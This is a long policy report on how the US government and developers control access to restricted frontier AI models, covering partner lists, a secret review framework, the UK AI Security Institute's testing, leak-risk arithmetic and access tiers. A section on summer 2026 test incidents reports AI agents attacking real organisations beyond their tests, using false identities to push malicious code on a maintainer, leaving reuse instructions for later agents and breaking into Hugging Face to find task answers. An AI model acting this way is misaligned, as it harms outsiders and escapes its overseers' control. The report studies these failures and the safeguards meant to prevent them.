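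In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The exact terms of the commitments are also secret, so outsiders could not judge an accusation that Anthropic had broken them.

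The government kept some influence over partners after the controls ended. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply a foreign customer such as a bank in Tokyo, but on 30 June it was still coordinating with officials on when its international partners could regain access. The EU agency ENISA did not get Mythos 5 until September. Either the company had agreed to consult the government on foreign partners, or it thought acting alone would be unwise.

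Concern about one partner may have contributed to the delay. Semafor reports that US officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. The officials reportedly meant a South Korean telecommunications company. Semafor does not accuse the company of leaking anything. If the concern was well founded, the government may have known something about the company that Anthropic's vetting had missed.

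### What partners and allies lost

The suspension cut off companies and agencies that had done nothing wrong. Since the annex of 26 June included government agencies, the order probably interrupted some of the US government's own work. Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected, so partners apparently still had access to Mythos Preview, the older model they had been using since April.

Although Canada is a Five Eyes partner, the order treated Canadians like any other foreigners. On 14 June, Prime Minister Mark Carney blamed the situation on over-reliance on certain models, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). He said that nobody had done anything wrong, but thought it would be wrong to accept the situation and not "build out and diversify".

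European officials complained to Semafor about depending on decisions made in Washington. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, calls the American approach volatile and notes that the first approved organisations were all from the US. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models while criticising Europe for not having a stronger AI industry.

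*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the suspension will strengthen calls for AI that countries control themselves. It mentions a group of British companies, including BAE Systems, that had just announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Such a project takes more than a few days to plan, so the suspension can't have been the original reason for it, but it gave supporters a good example to cite.

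RUSI also expects some countries to turn to models with freely available weights, many of them Chinese. An ally that did so could not lose access overnight, but Washington would have no way to monitor or stop its use of the model. Other allies might still want the best American models but ask to run them on their own machines. That would protect them from another sudden shutdown but put copies of the weights in more places, so an order meant to keep a model from hostile actors could eventually make a serious leak more likely. But none of the reports on the suspension describes an ally making such a request.

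### Gold Eagle and control of the lists

On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a software-flaw clearinghouse that the June order had called for. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it together. AI companies, security firms, banks and utilities use it to avoid searching for the same flaws twice. A team of government and industry engineers confirms the flaws and decides which to fix first. The White House would not name the participating companies (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

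A shared team could help check and patch flaws faster. But a thief who broke into Gold Eagle might find unpatched flaws in software used across the country, not just at one bank.

CNBC soon reported a second role for Gold Eagle, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Two people familiar with the matter said that the government now had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, and one source said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of these approvals. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

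Formally, the official is right. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* explains that Gold Eagle handles flaws and does not change the separate process for reviewing models and choosing partners. That process is also voluntary. CNBC's unnamed sources may have confused two programmes that began in the same summer.

Developers nevertheless had strong reasons to treat the government's opinion as binding. OpenAI had already held back GPT-5.6 in June because the government asked it to. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, and sees this as the government formally approving public releases. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path. After seeing Anthropic lose its best models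 for 18 days, a developer would probably not add a partner that officials opposed.

### The August framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the review process. On Tuesday 4 August they presented a finished framework at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework but that the administration did not plan to publish it. Most of what is known about it comes from people who described it to reporters.

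According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework covers only closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. A covered model must also have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. It does not restrict open models after their release. A closed model could therefore spend a month in review while a competitor published the weights of one that was nearly as good.

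During the 30-day review, the model must stay in a high-security environment. The framework limits employees' access to it and requires detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of government take part in the review and have encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions.

These are sensible precautions, though logs did little good at Trenchant, where the thief could read them. The reports don't say who would check the government's logs. They also don't say whether agencies would receive a copy of the weights or use the model on the developer's machines. If agencies received the weights, the review would create another copy that someone could steal, even before any other partner had access.

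Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that nobody outside the process knew whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. Companies were confused too. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner programme as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", although people outside the administration could not explain it.

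The framework was still secret in the autumn. Reed (2026) reported on 1 November, in *White House withholds AI testing framework records*, that someone had sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. The White House cyber office withheld all 30, citing national security among its reasons.

### Who should choose the partners

The government's case for helping to choose partners rests on the danger from hostile states. The Indian Express reports that officials feared misuse by military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere. Such services can set up front companies, recruit a partner's employees or break into its network. American intelligence agencies may know which firms these services have targeted, while a developer usually doesn't. A developer also earns money from each partner, so it has some reason to overlook warning signs.

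There is also a reasonable case for some secrecy. A public list of partners would show foreign spies which companies to attack, and a public threshold might help a developer train a model to score just below it. An official who learned that a hostile intelligence service controlled one partner's account would need to act within hours, which is far too soon for public consultation.

But this argument supports targeted action against suspicious partners much better than it supports the 12 June order. If officials distrusted one telecommunications company, they could have asked Anthropic to suspend that company's access. Instead, the order covered Canadian civil servants and Anthropic's own researchers. And if officials thought Fable 5's safeguards were dangerously weak, barring foreigners was a strange remedy, since American criminals could have exploited the same weakness.

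For any system that gives some people more access than others, RUSI asks who sets the levels, what published criteria they use, and what those left out can do about it. The American system does badly on all three. The NSA's director decides which models it covers, several agencies review them, and the Commerce Department can overrule everyone by private letter, so a company left off a list would struggle even to find the right official to ask. No criteria for partners are public. By its own terms, the June order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

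John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, told The Indian Express that "no one knows how these companies are picked" and argued that this gives the government too much power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". Altman would prefer that OpenAI pick them, but his concern is serious. An administration could use early access to reward friendly companies or punish critics, and nobody could prove it without knowing the criteria. Anthropic had particular reason to worry because the government had already blacklisted it in their dispute over military uses of AI.

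The developers' own lists did little better on RUSI's test, since Anthropic chose its first partners without publishing detailed criteria or offering an appeal. The government's involvement adds legal force and better intelligence about threats, but it also makes a mistaken rejection harder to get around. A company that Anthropic turned down could still apply to OpenAI, but if officials distrusted the company, it might not get access from either developer.

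RUSI cites the European Union as an example of a more open approach. The EU's AI Act lets officials demand access to a model and bring in independent experts to test it, and published law sets out when and how they can do so. These powers cover only testing, so they don't settle who should become a partner.

The United States could publish its rules for partners while keeping the partners' names and the classified tests secret. The rules might require a partner to maintain important software, disclose who owns it, meet certain security standards and have the staff to fix flaws. A company that officials rejected could ask a different office to review the decision. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could use an existing export category for newly controlled items to tell all developers at once which technical features of models concern it. Foreign partners would then have some warning that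 a model might become unavailable.

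## Access for outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute

Developers also share restricted models with outside testers, who look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Testers often receive a model before its release and with its safeguards switched off, so a login stolen from a tester could be more useful to a thief than one stolen from a partner firm such as a bank.

Testers have good reasons to ask for access before release and for a version of the model without filters. If they find a weak safeguard before release, the developer can repair it before attackers have the model. If filters block every request for attack code, testers learn that the filters work but not what the model could do for someone who got past them.

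A tester's account is also hard to monitor because testers are supposed to make requests that would look alarming from anyone else. The Discord group that used Claude Mythos Preview in April reportedly included someone with a contract evaluator's permissions.

The British government set up the best-known state tester, the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. It has about 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. AISI can't approve or ban a model, and developers give it access voluntarily. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains that AISI's researchers remove many of the restrictions found in public versions of models. In April AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive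 Mythos Preview for safety testing.

### RUSI's framework

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which RUSI published in May, links each kind of access to the risks it brings. It draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, some of them from AI developers. Google supported the project. The paper covers testing companies and independent researchers but not government regulators, so it doesn't directly address a state body like AISI, though most of the same risks apply.

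The framework uses three levels of access. The paper rates the risks for narrower types of access, which the table simplifies.

| Level | What the tester gets | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to prompts, and basic documentation | Ways around the safeguards, distillation from collected answers |
| Grey-box | Some internal data, more documentation and sometimes the ability to retrain the model | The same, plus changes that weaken the safeguards |
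| White-box | The weights, the training data and detailed design documents | Theft or accidental exposure of the weights, hidden changes to the model |

Black-box testing is the safest for the developer but can miss a lot. A tester can try only a limited number of prompts and, without knowing how the model works, may misjudge why it gave a particular answer. White-box access probably gives the most accurate picture of a model's risks, according to Hurel and colleagues, but it also lets a dishonest tester steal the weights. They rate access that allows changes to a model's internals as the most dangerous type, because someone could plant a hidden fault that affects every later user.

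Nearly every type of access carries the risk that someone will steal a tester's login or that the login will keep working after the test ends. A tester's results are also sensitive because they can list a model's known weaknesses, and the risk of accidentally exposing these results is high, according to the paper.

The proposed controls are mostly standard computer security. Developers should make logins expire automatically, require hardware keys and let testers examine weights only in sealed computing environments that prevent copying. Testers should train their staff and promise to report any breach. These measures would help more against careless testers than dishonest ones, who could still write down the model's outputs.

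Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and many of their examples, including LLaMA, come from contexts other than testing. A developer can therefore use the framework to decide what to check before admitting a tester, but not to estimate how often testers cause leaks.

The first recommendation in RUSI's overview of the paper is "Do not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation". A developer that refuses a tester deeper access lowers the risk of theft, but may release a model with a flaw that the tester would have caught. The advice is sound on whether to test, but it leaves open how much security a developer should demand first. Events that summer showed that the level of security matters.

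### The summer 2026 incidents

The RUSI paper concentrates on human attackers and human mistakes, and covers models that misbehave on their own only briefly. Between April and July 2026, human mistakes and model behaviour together caused several tests to go wrong, and AI models attacked real organisations.

#### Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular

On 30 July Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, affecting three organisations. Irregular, a private firm that specialises in testing AI models' cyber skills, supplied the test environment. It should have been sealed off from the internet, but someone had misconfigured it, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026).

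Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, so they had some reason to treat the systems they found as part of the exercise. The models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 identified them as real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 did the same at first, then went back to assuming it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped, although Anthropic said that even this model had gone further than the company wanted.

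On 4 August OpenAI reported the same kind of failure in Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models, where a misconfigured environment had again let the models reach the public internet. Irregular told OpenAI that it had fixed the problems and added safeguards. Because Irregular worked for both developers, weaknesses in its systems exposed outsiders to both companies' models. Eastern Eye reports that Meta has also disclosed incidents involving its coding model.

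#### The AI Security Institute's tests

AISI's incident was different because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so that they would have the tools a real attacker would have. It had also switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran one cyber test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an AI agent (a model that works through a task on its own) acted against real people or organisations outside the test, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

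In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI said that the most serious attempts had failed but that some actions had a limited effect in the real world.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. But the tests had been running since 25 July, and AISI acknowledged that nobody had been monitoring the agents in real time, according to Euro.cz's *AI agenti si vytvořili falešné identity*.

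The reports include no case of an outsider obtaining Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol through these tests. However, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. A person who found the messages might have been able to do the same. So a test can make attack material available to strangers even if the model and its login stay secure.

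Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, while AISI had 10 bad runs out of 122. This difference doesn't show that AISI is far more careless, because the two began with different levels of access. Anthropic's models were supposed to be sealed off and could reach outsiders only if something had gone wrong, while every AISI run began with an internet connection. AISI's mistake was to combine that connection with weakened safeguards and no live monitoring.

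Developers' own tests can fail in similar ways. In July, OpenAI's models found a way onto the internet during an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to look for the answer to their task. Outside testers add risk, but a developer that did all its own testing would still face some risk.

#### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October it announced that it could resume most testing, after working with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on a first round of improvements. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI had tightened control over internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them.

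Live monitoring is probably the most valuable of these changes because it would give staff a chance to stop an agent at its first contact with a real person, whatever had made that contact possible. Because of the pause, one of the few government bodies able to run such tests held back the most dangerous ones for about two months. RUSI had warned about this kind of delay. AISI was right to accept the delay, since another incident could have hurt someone and might have led developers to withdraw their models.

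### The dispute over who tests first

In September 2026, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given AISI its new restricted model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". De Zoete said AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

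On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior US official explained to Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official also pointed out that the developers were American and said that Washington had treated all their new top models this way.

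A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government publicly played down the request, saying that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies, and that "these risks do not stop at national borders". OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond.

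Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. If those were the models, AISI could presumably have used the public versions like any other customer, but it would have lost the chance to test them before release, and perhaps also access to the versions with safeguards off.

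Mint takes the missing Mythos 5.1 as a sign that Anthropic was following the White House's request. That is plausible, but Anthropic has not confirmed it. The company had withheld the model from every organisation outside the United States, so it may instead have been following a broader restriction or its own judgement.

#### What has happened since

The White House reportedly dropped its request within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access to their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters' questions.

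Later reports support the claim that AISI's access had improved, at least for some developers' models. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not list them all. He also acknowledged that a country that depends on foreign technology can't assume its access will last, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

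On 1 December AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards disabled, so OpenAI was still giving AISI more access than ordinary customers get. Both models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had taken five months to design, build and secure. AISI cautioned that the network had no human defenders and that a misconfigured router had given the models an easier start than intended. The router mistake had no effect outside the simulation, but it shows that such tests are hard to set up correctly.

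The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI plans to test other companies' models on the same network. As of early December, nobody appears to have said publicly whether AISI has received Mythos 5.1 or its successor, Mythos 5.2.

### What Britain gives in return

AISI mainly gives developers test results. Its specialists attack a model's safeguards, report what they find and check the developer's fixes. In one case, they got OpenAI's newest chatbot to provide hacking tips after about six hours. This testing can catch problems that other testers miss. For example, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 after Anthropic's paid testers had found none.

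Britain also pays for much of this work. The government has backed AISI with £360 million in total, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026 alone. The annual gap is therefore smaller than it looks, but AISI is clearly the larger body.

AISI shares its methods with other governments too. In July, it and its counterparts in a ten-member network completed their first guide to good practice in testing AI (the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). In October, it offered to help developers write technical standards and named the US testing centre among its partners (the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026)). The US government can use these methods even if AISI tests second, so they give Britain little leverage over who tests first.

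*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Parliament could give it that power, but an American developer might then face a British demand for a model and a US order not to export it. The developer would probably obey the US government, which could shut down its whole business.

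### What is lost if Britain tests second

The US has a reasonable case for getting access first when a model can find flaws in its government systems. Until US agencies fix those flaws, each foreign organisation that has the model is another place where someone could discover or steal them. Washington also has reason to ask about AISI's security after the July incident, although the reports contain no mention of US officials raising it. But OpenAI's own test led to a break-in the same month, so a poor safety record is not a good reason to single out a foreign tester.

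How much is lost depends on whether the developer waits for AISI before releasing the model. In April, AISI published findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced it, though AISI may have started testing earlier. If a developer left a week or two between the 30-day US review and release, AISI could still find serious problems before release. If the developer released the model as soon as the US review ended, attackers could already use it while AISI was testing it.

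A delay would also affect British organisations that never use the model. After AISI's December results, the NCSC told them to revisit their risk assessments. If the tests had come a month later, the warning would have too, and a hospital would have had less time to decide which systems to repair first. American agencies could pass on their own findings, but Britain would then depend on what they chose to share.

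AISI's directors warned the prime minister on 30 November about a longer delay. According to Inc. Russia, developers increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some, so governments risk learning late what the models can do. Giving testers access shortly before release would not solve this problem, whichever country tested first.

The two governments could test at the same time on machines that the developer controls. AISI would get its results sooner, and the developer could cut off access if something went wrong. The US government would have to accept that British testers might learn about flaws in American systems before anyone had fixed them. That risk seems worth taking for a second opinion from a close intelligence ally, provided that AISI keeps its new controls and reports what it finds to the affected agencies first.

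## How the risk of a leak grows with the number of partners, and what reduces it

Every tester, company or agency that receives a restricted model adds some chance of a leak. Nobody seems to have measured that chance, but arithmetic shows how small risks add up across many partners and which assumptions matter most.

### A simple model

If a developer gives a model to N partners and each partner leaks it an average of r times a year, the average number of leaks over a lead time of T years is r × N × T. If the leaks are independent of one another and equally likely at any moment, the chance of at least one leak in that time is 1 − e^(−rNT), where e is about 2.718.

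This example assumes an invented leak rate of 1% per partner per year, or an average of one leak per partner per century, and a lead time of half a year. With 50 partners, the average number of leaks is 0.25 and the chance of at least one is 22%. With 200 partners, the average is 1 and the chance is 63%. Project Glasswing had roughly 50 partners before 2 June and 200 after, going by the counts in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). A programme that grew from 50 partners to 200 after eight weeks, as Glasswing did, would have a 54% chance of at least one leak over the half year.

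Each new partner raises the chance of at least one leak by slightly less than the one before. The 51st adds about 0.4 percentage points and the 201st about 0.2. The increase shrinks because it becomes more likely that another partner has already leaked the model, not because later partners are more careful. The average number of leaks still rises by the same amount with every partner, and a second leak can do further harm, since it might reach a criminal gang when the first reached only hobbyists.

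Now suppose that all the partners depend on one contractor, which has a 20% chance of leaking each year, a figure invented for illustration. The chance of at least one leak rises to 30% with 50 partners and 67% with 200. The contractor adds as much risk as 20 ordinary partners, so a developer with a small programme would reduce its risk more by replacing the contractor than by turning away ten partners.

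The timing of a leak also matters, because defenders lose very little if it happens in the last week of the lead time. If outsiders keep the model after a leak, as they would with stolen weights, the average share of the lead time lost is 1 − (1 − e^(−rNT))/(rNT). Excluding the contractor, this is about 12% with 50 partners and 37% with 200.

The loss is much smaller if the developer can withdraw access. If it cuts outsiders off after two weeks, about as long as the Discord group had Mythos before the press reported it, the average loss falls to about 2% with 50 partners and 7% with 200. These figures leave out any exploits the outsiders saved. They also assume that the developer notices the leak. If a leak goes undetected for as long as the thefts at Trenchant did, being able to withdraw access does not reduce the loss.

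### Where the model fails

Some partners are more likely to leak than others. Suppose that 180 of the 200 partners leak at 0.1% a year and the other 20 at 9.1%. The average is still 1% and the chance of at least one leak is still 63%. If the developer removes the 20 careless partners, the chance falls to 9%. If it removes 20 careful ones, the chance barely changes. The number of partners is therefore a poor guide to the risk unless one also knows who they are.

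Failures can also be linked, because many partners use the same cloud services, login products and software libraries. A single flaw might expose dozens of accounts at once. For the same average number of leaks, this makes a period with no leaks more likely than the formula suggests, but periods with leaks will tend to have more of them. Cancelling one account does not help much if the same flaw has exposed many others.

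The biggest problem is that nobody knows r, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Invented leak rate per partner per year | Chance of a leak in half a year, 50 partners | Chance of a leak in half a year, 200 partners |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% |
| 5% | 71% | 99% |

The April leak doesn't show which row is closest to the truth. If it counts as a partner's leak, partners had one known leak in roughly eight partner-years (about 50 partners with the model for eight weeks). With a single event, a standard 95% confidence interval for the yearly rate per partner runs from 0.3% to 73%. If the leak was the contractor's alone, the partners had no known leaks in that period, which is even weaker evidence of how careful they were.

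A longer record without leaks would help, but only slowly. If 200 partners went half a year without a leak, the true rate could still be 3% a year per partner, because at that rate there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no leaks. Some leaks also go undetected, especially when the thief is selling what he took.

### Grimes's estimate of how well people keep secrets

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a very similar formula to work out how long large conspiracies could last. He counted people instead of organisations and estimated each person's yearly chance of exposing the secret, on purpose or by accident.

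Grimes took three real secrets that had come out. The contractor Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance programme, after about six years. In the Tuskegee study, US health officials left men with syphilis untreated for 25 years after they knew that penicillin would cure it. The FBI's use of unsound forensic tests lasted about six years after a scientist there began to complain. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and he worked backwards from that.

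The estimated leak rate was about 4 in a million per person per year for the NSA and Tuskegee cases, and 245 in a million for the FBI. At the FBI rate, a partner with about 40 people who can use the model would have about a 1% chance of a leak each year. At the NSA rate, a partner would need about 2,400 users to reach the same risk. The invented figure of 1% is therefore not absurd, but the two rates differ by a factor of about 60, and both may be wrong for AI models.

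Grimes acknowledges that using only exposed secrets may make his estimates too high. But he deliberately used large headcounts, which pushes the estimates down. For the NSA, he counted all 30,000 staff, although far fewer would have known about PRISM.

The motives also differ. Snowden and the others who exposed these secrets wanted to reveal wrongdoing, while an engineer at a bank that uses Mythos to check its own software has none to report. She might still sell her login or share it with a friend, but the three cases don't show how often people do that.

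Grimes also left out exposure by outsiders. This omission matters little for a conspiracy, but hackers who steal an honest employee's password are one of the main dangers to a restricted model. His rates could therefore be far too low for a partner with loyal staff and weak computer security.

Both formulas also assume that the risk stays constant over time. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which uses the same model, calls the process "memoryless", meaning that someone who has kept a secret for ten years is as likely to reveal it tomorrow as someone who learned it today. The risk may be highest in the first days of a new model, because staff are still setting up accounts and permissions, and the April group reportedly gained access on launch day.

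A *Correction* by Grimes (2016) extended the formula to groups that grow or shrink, and one would treat a programme like Glasswing as such a group. The correction left his conclusions unchanged, including his view that secrets last mainly because few people know them.

### Logins and the people who hold them

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program from one access tier to three, all of which include Mythos models. Higher tiers allow more dangerous work and require more security, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

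| Tier | Who can apply | Approved users | Security the organisation must confirm it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations doing defensive work | No default limit | Multi-factor login, and access keys replaced at least every seven days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that carry out authorised mock attacks | Up to 75 | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks |
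| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | The same, plus single sign-on and centrally managed devices with malware protection |

Phishing-resistant login stops an attacker who tricks an employee into typing a password on a fake website. The employee logs in with a hardware key or a passkey stored on her device, either of which works only with the real site. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends it in *Google Common Controls* against password theft as well as phishing, but warns that adopting it can take time, especially on mobile devices. OpenAI requires such a login from individuals who use its most permissive models and has arranged discounted hardware keys for its users, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys*.

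There are strong reasons to require strong login in general, but it would probably not have prevented the April leak. The Discord group reportedly included someone with a valid account, and strong login doesn't stop an approved user from opening a model he shouldn't.

Expiring keys limit the harm when an engineer leaves an access key in code she posts online, because the key stops working within a week even if nobody notices the mistake. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access partners can no longer use long-lived keys. Anthropic wants them to switch to a system in which a partner's software proves its identity through an account it already has, such as one with Amazon's cloud, and receives a short-lived credential. According to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*, this leaves no permanent key to leak.

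Switching to the new system takes mostly engineering work, since a partner has to change every program that uses the old kind of key. The new system also doesn't help if an intruder controls the partner's cloud account, because the intruder can request new credentials for as long as that control lasts. The programme's rules for the two upper tiers are inconsistent. Partners must replace keys every seven days under the application instructions, but turn them off under the set-up instructions.

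#### Fewer users, and better ones

The limits of 75 and 25 users reduce the part of the risk that grows with the number of users. If Grimes's FBI rate applied, the chance of a leak in a given year would be about 0.6% with 25 users and 1.8% with 75, compared with roughly 22% for a company that gave 1,000 people access. Even if that rate is wrong, leaks by users should fall roughly in proportion to the number of users.

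Anthropic enforces the limit on users in its own software. If a partner on the company's direct service exceeds it, all of that partner's teams lose access until the number of users falls back within the limit. Only members of the team named in the application may join. This could slow a large bank's response to an attack, when it wants every available specialist to help. The limit also doesn't cover colleagues who only read the results, and they can leak a list of unfixed flaws as easily as a user can.

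Vetting deals with differences between partners. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives several grounds for refusal, including the risk that someone will divert the capabilities or that a government will compel the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible signs of a higher leak rate, but Anthropic has to judge them largely from public records and what applicants tell it.

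Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. That is quick for a tier that includes a Mythos model, though this tier keeps more of the safeguards. The tier also opens the programme to far more partners than Glasswing had. With 2,000 partners, the hypothetical 1% annual leak rate per partner gives an average of ten leaks in half a year and makes at least one almost certain. A developer running a programme of that size has to expect leaks and limit both what each one gives outsiders and how long it lasts.

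Existing partners joined on easier terms than new ones. Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access, the highest tier, without a new review for current models, and existing customers could keep their old security requirements. Anthropic probably wanted to avoid interrupting their work, and it had already required the 150 organisations added in June to meet security standards. Still, some of the partners with the most access may be working under older security rules than new partners.

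### Monitoring use and limiting what users receive

Anthropic requires partners in the programme to let it keep their prompts and answers so it can look for misuse. Keeping these records can't prevent a leak, but it can help Anthropic end one sooner. If someone in another country starts using a water company's account to write exploits, the records could help Anthropic notice and later work out what the intruder obtained. They could also reveal a partner that was collecting answers for distillation.

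The drawback for partners is that their confidential code and descriptions of their weaknesses are stored on another company's machines, where they could also be stolen. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, but that option was not yet generally available in early December.

Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use every model in the programme for internal work without Anthropic keeping a record of their prompts. These may well be large, careful companies that leak less often than most, but if one does leak, Anthropic will have much less evidence to investigate.

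Anthropic says that Amazon Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated warnings, which the programme normally requires. For now, only organisations with a retention exemption can join through Bedrock, and these are the partners whose use Anthropic is least able to examine.

Another approach is to share the model's results without giving direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model toward harmful work. In August the company began letting business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. Customers receive a description of each flaw, ratings of its severity and of the model's confidence, and a suggested fix, but they can't ask the model to write an exploit.

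This greatly reduces the value of a stolen login. A thief can run scans and read the findings but can't use Mythos 5 to plan an attack. The main drawback for defenders is that they can't use the model to prove that a flaw is exploitable, which would help them decide what to repair first.

The findings are still sensitive. Anthropic says the product is for code that the customer owns, but its announcement does not explain how the company checks ownership. Anyone can copy open-source code, so a criminal with a business account might be able to have Mythos 5 list the flaws in a program that thousands of companies use. The same risk applies to products that other security firms build on the model, though Anthropic approves each one separately and does not yet approve any that let customers write their own prompts.

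The limits on outgoing traffic in the upper tiers make it harder for an intruder to send a stolen list of flaws out of the partner's network. They can also stop a model from attacking outsiders during a test. Such attacks happened in the summer, when test environments were connected to the internet. The limits are inconvenient for partners because software often needs the internet for updates and code libraries, and every exception partners allow creates a possible route out of the network.

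### Partners' contractors

The hypothetical contractor with a 20% leak rate shows why a developer needs rules for companies it has never dealt with. Under Anthropic's programme, a partner that relies on outside testers should have the testing firm submit its own application, so that Anthropic can check the firm and close its account separately. A partner that uses the model to serve its own customers without permission can lose its place in the programme.

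These rules don't cover every supplier that could cause a leak. A cloud storage company may hold a partner's lists of unfixed flaws without ever using Mythos, so it has no reason to apply. Under American defence contracts, a contractor that stores sensitive government information with an outside cloud company must ensure that the company meets a set federal security standard, according to a Google guide for customers. A developer could similarly make partners responsible for anyone who stores findings from a restricted model.

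The defence rules also vary in how much they rely on companies to assess themselves. At the lowest level, a contractor checks itself once a year against 15 requirements. The middle level has 110 requirements, and some contractors need an outside assessor every three years. The highest level adds 24 more, and a government agency does the assessment.

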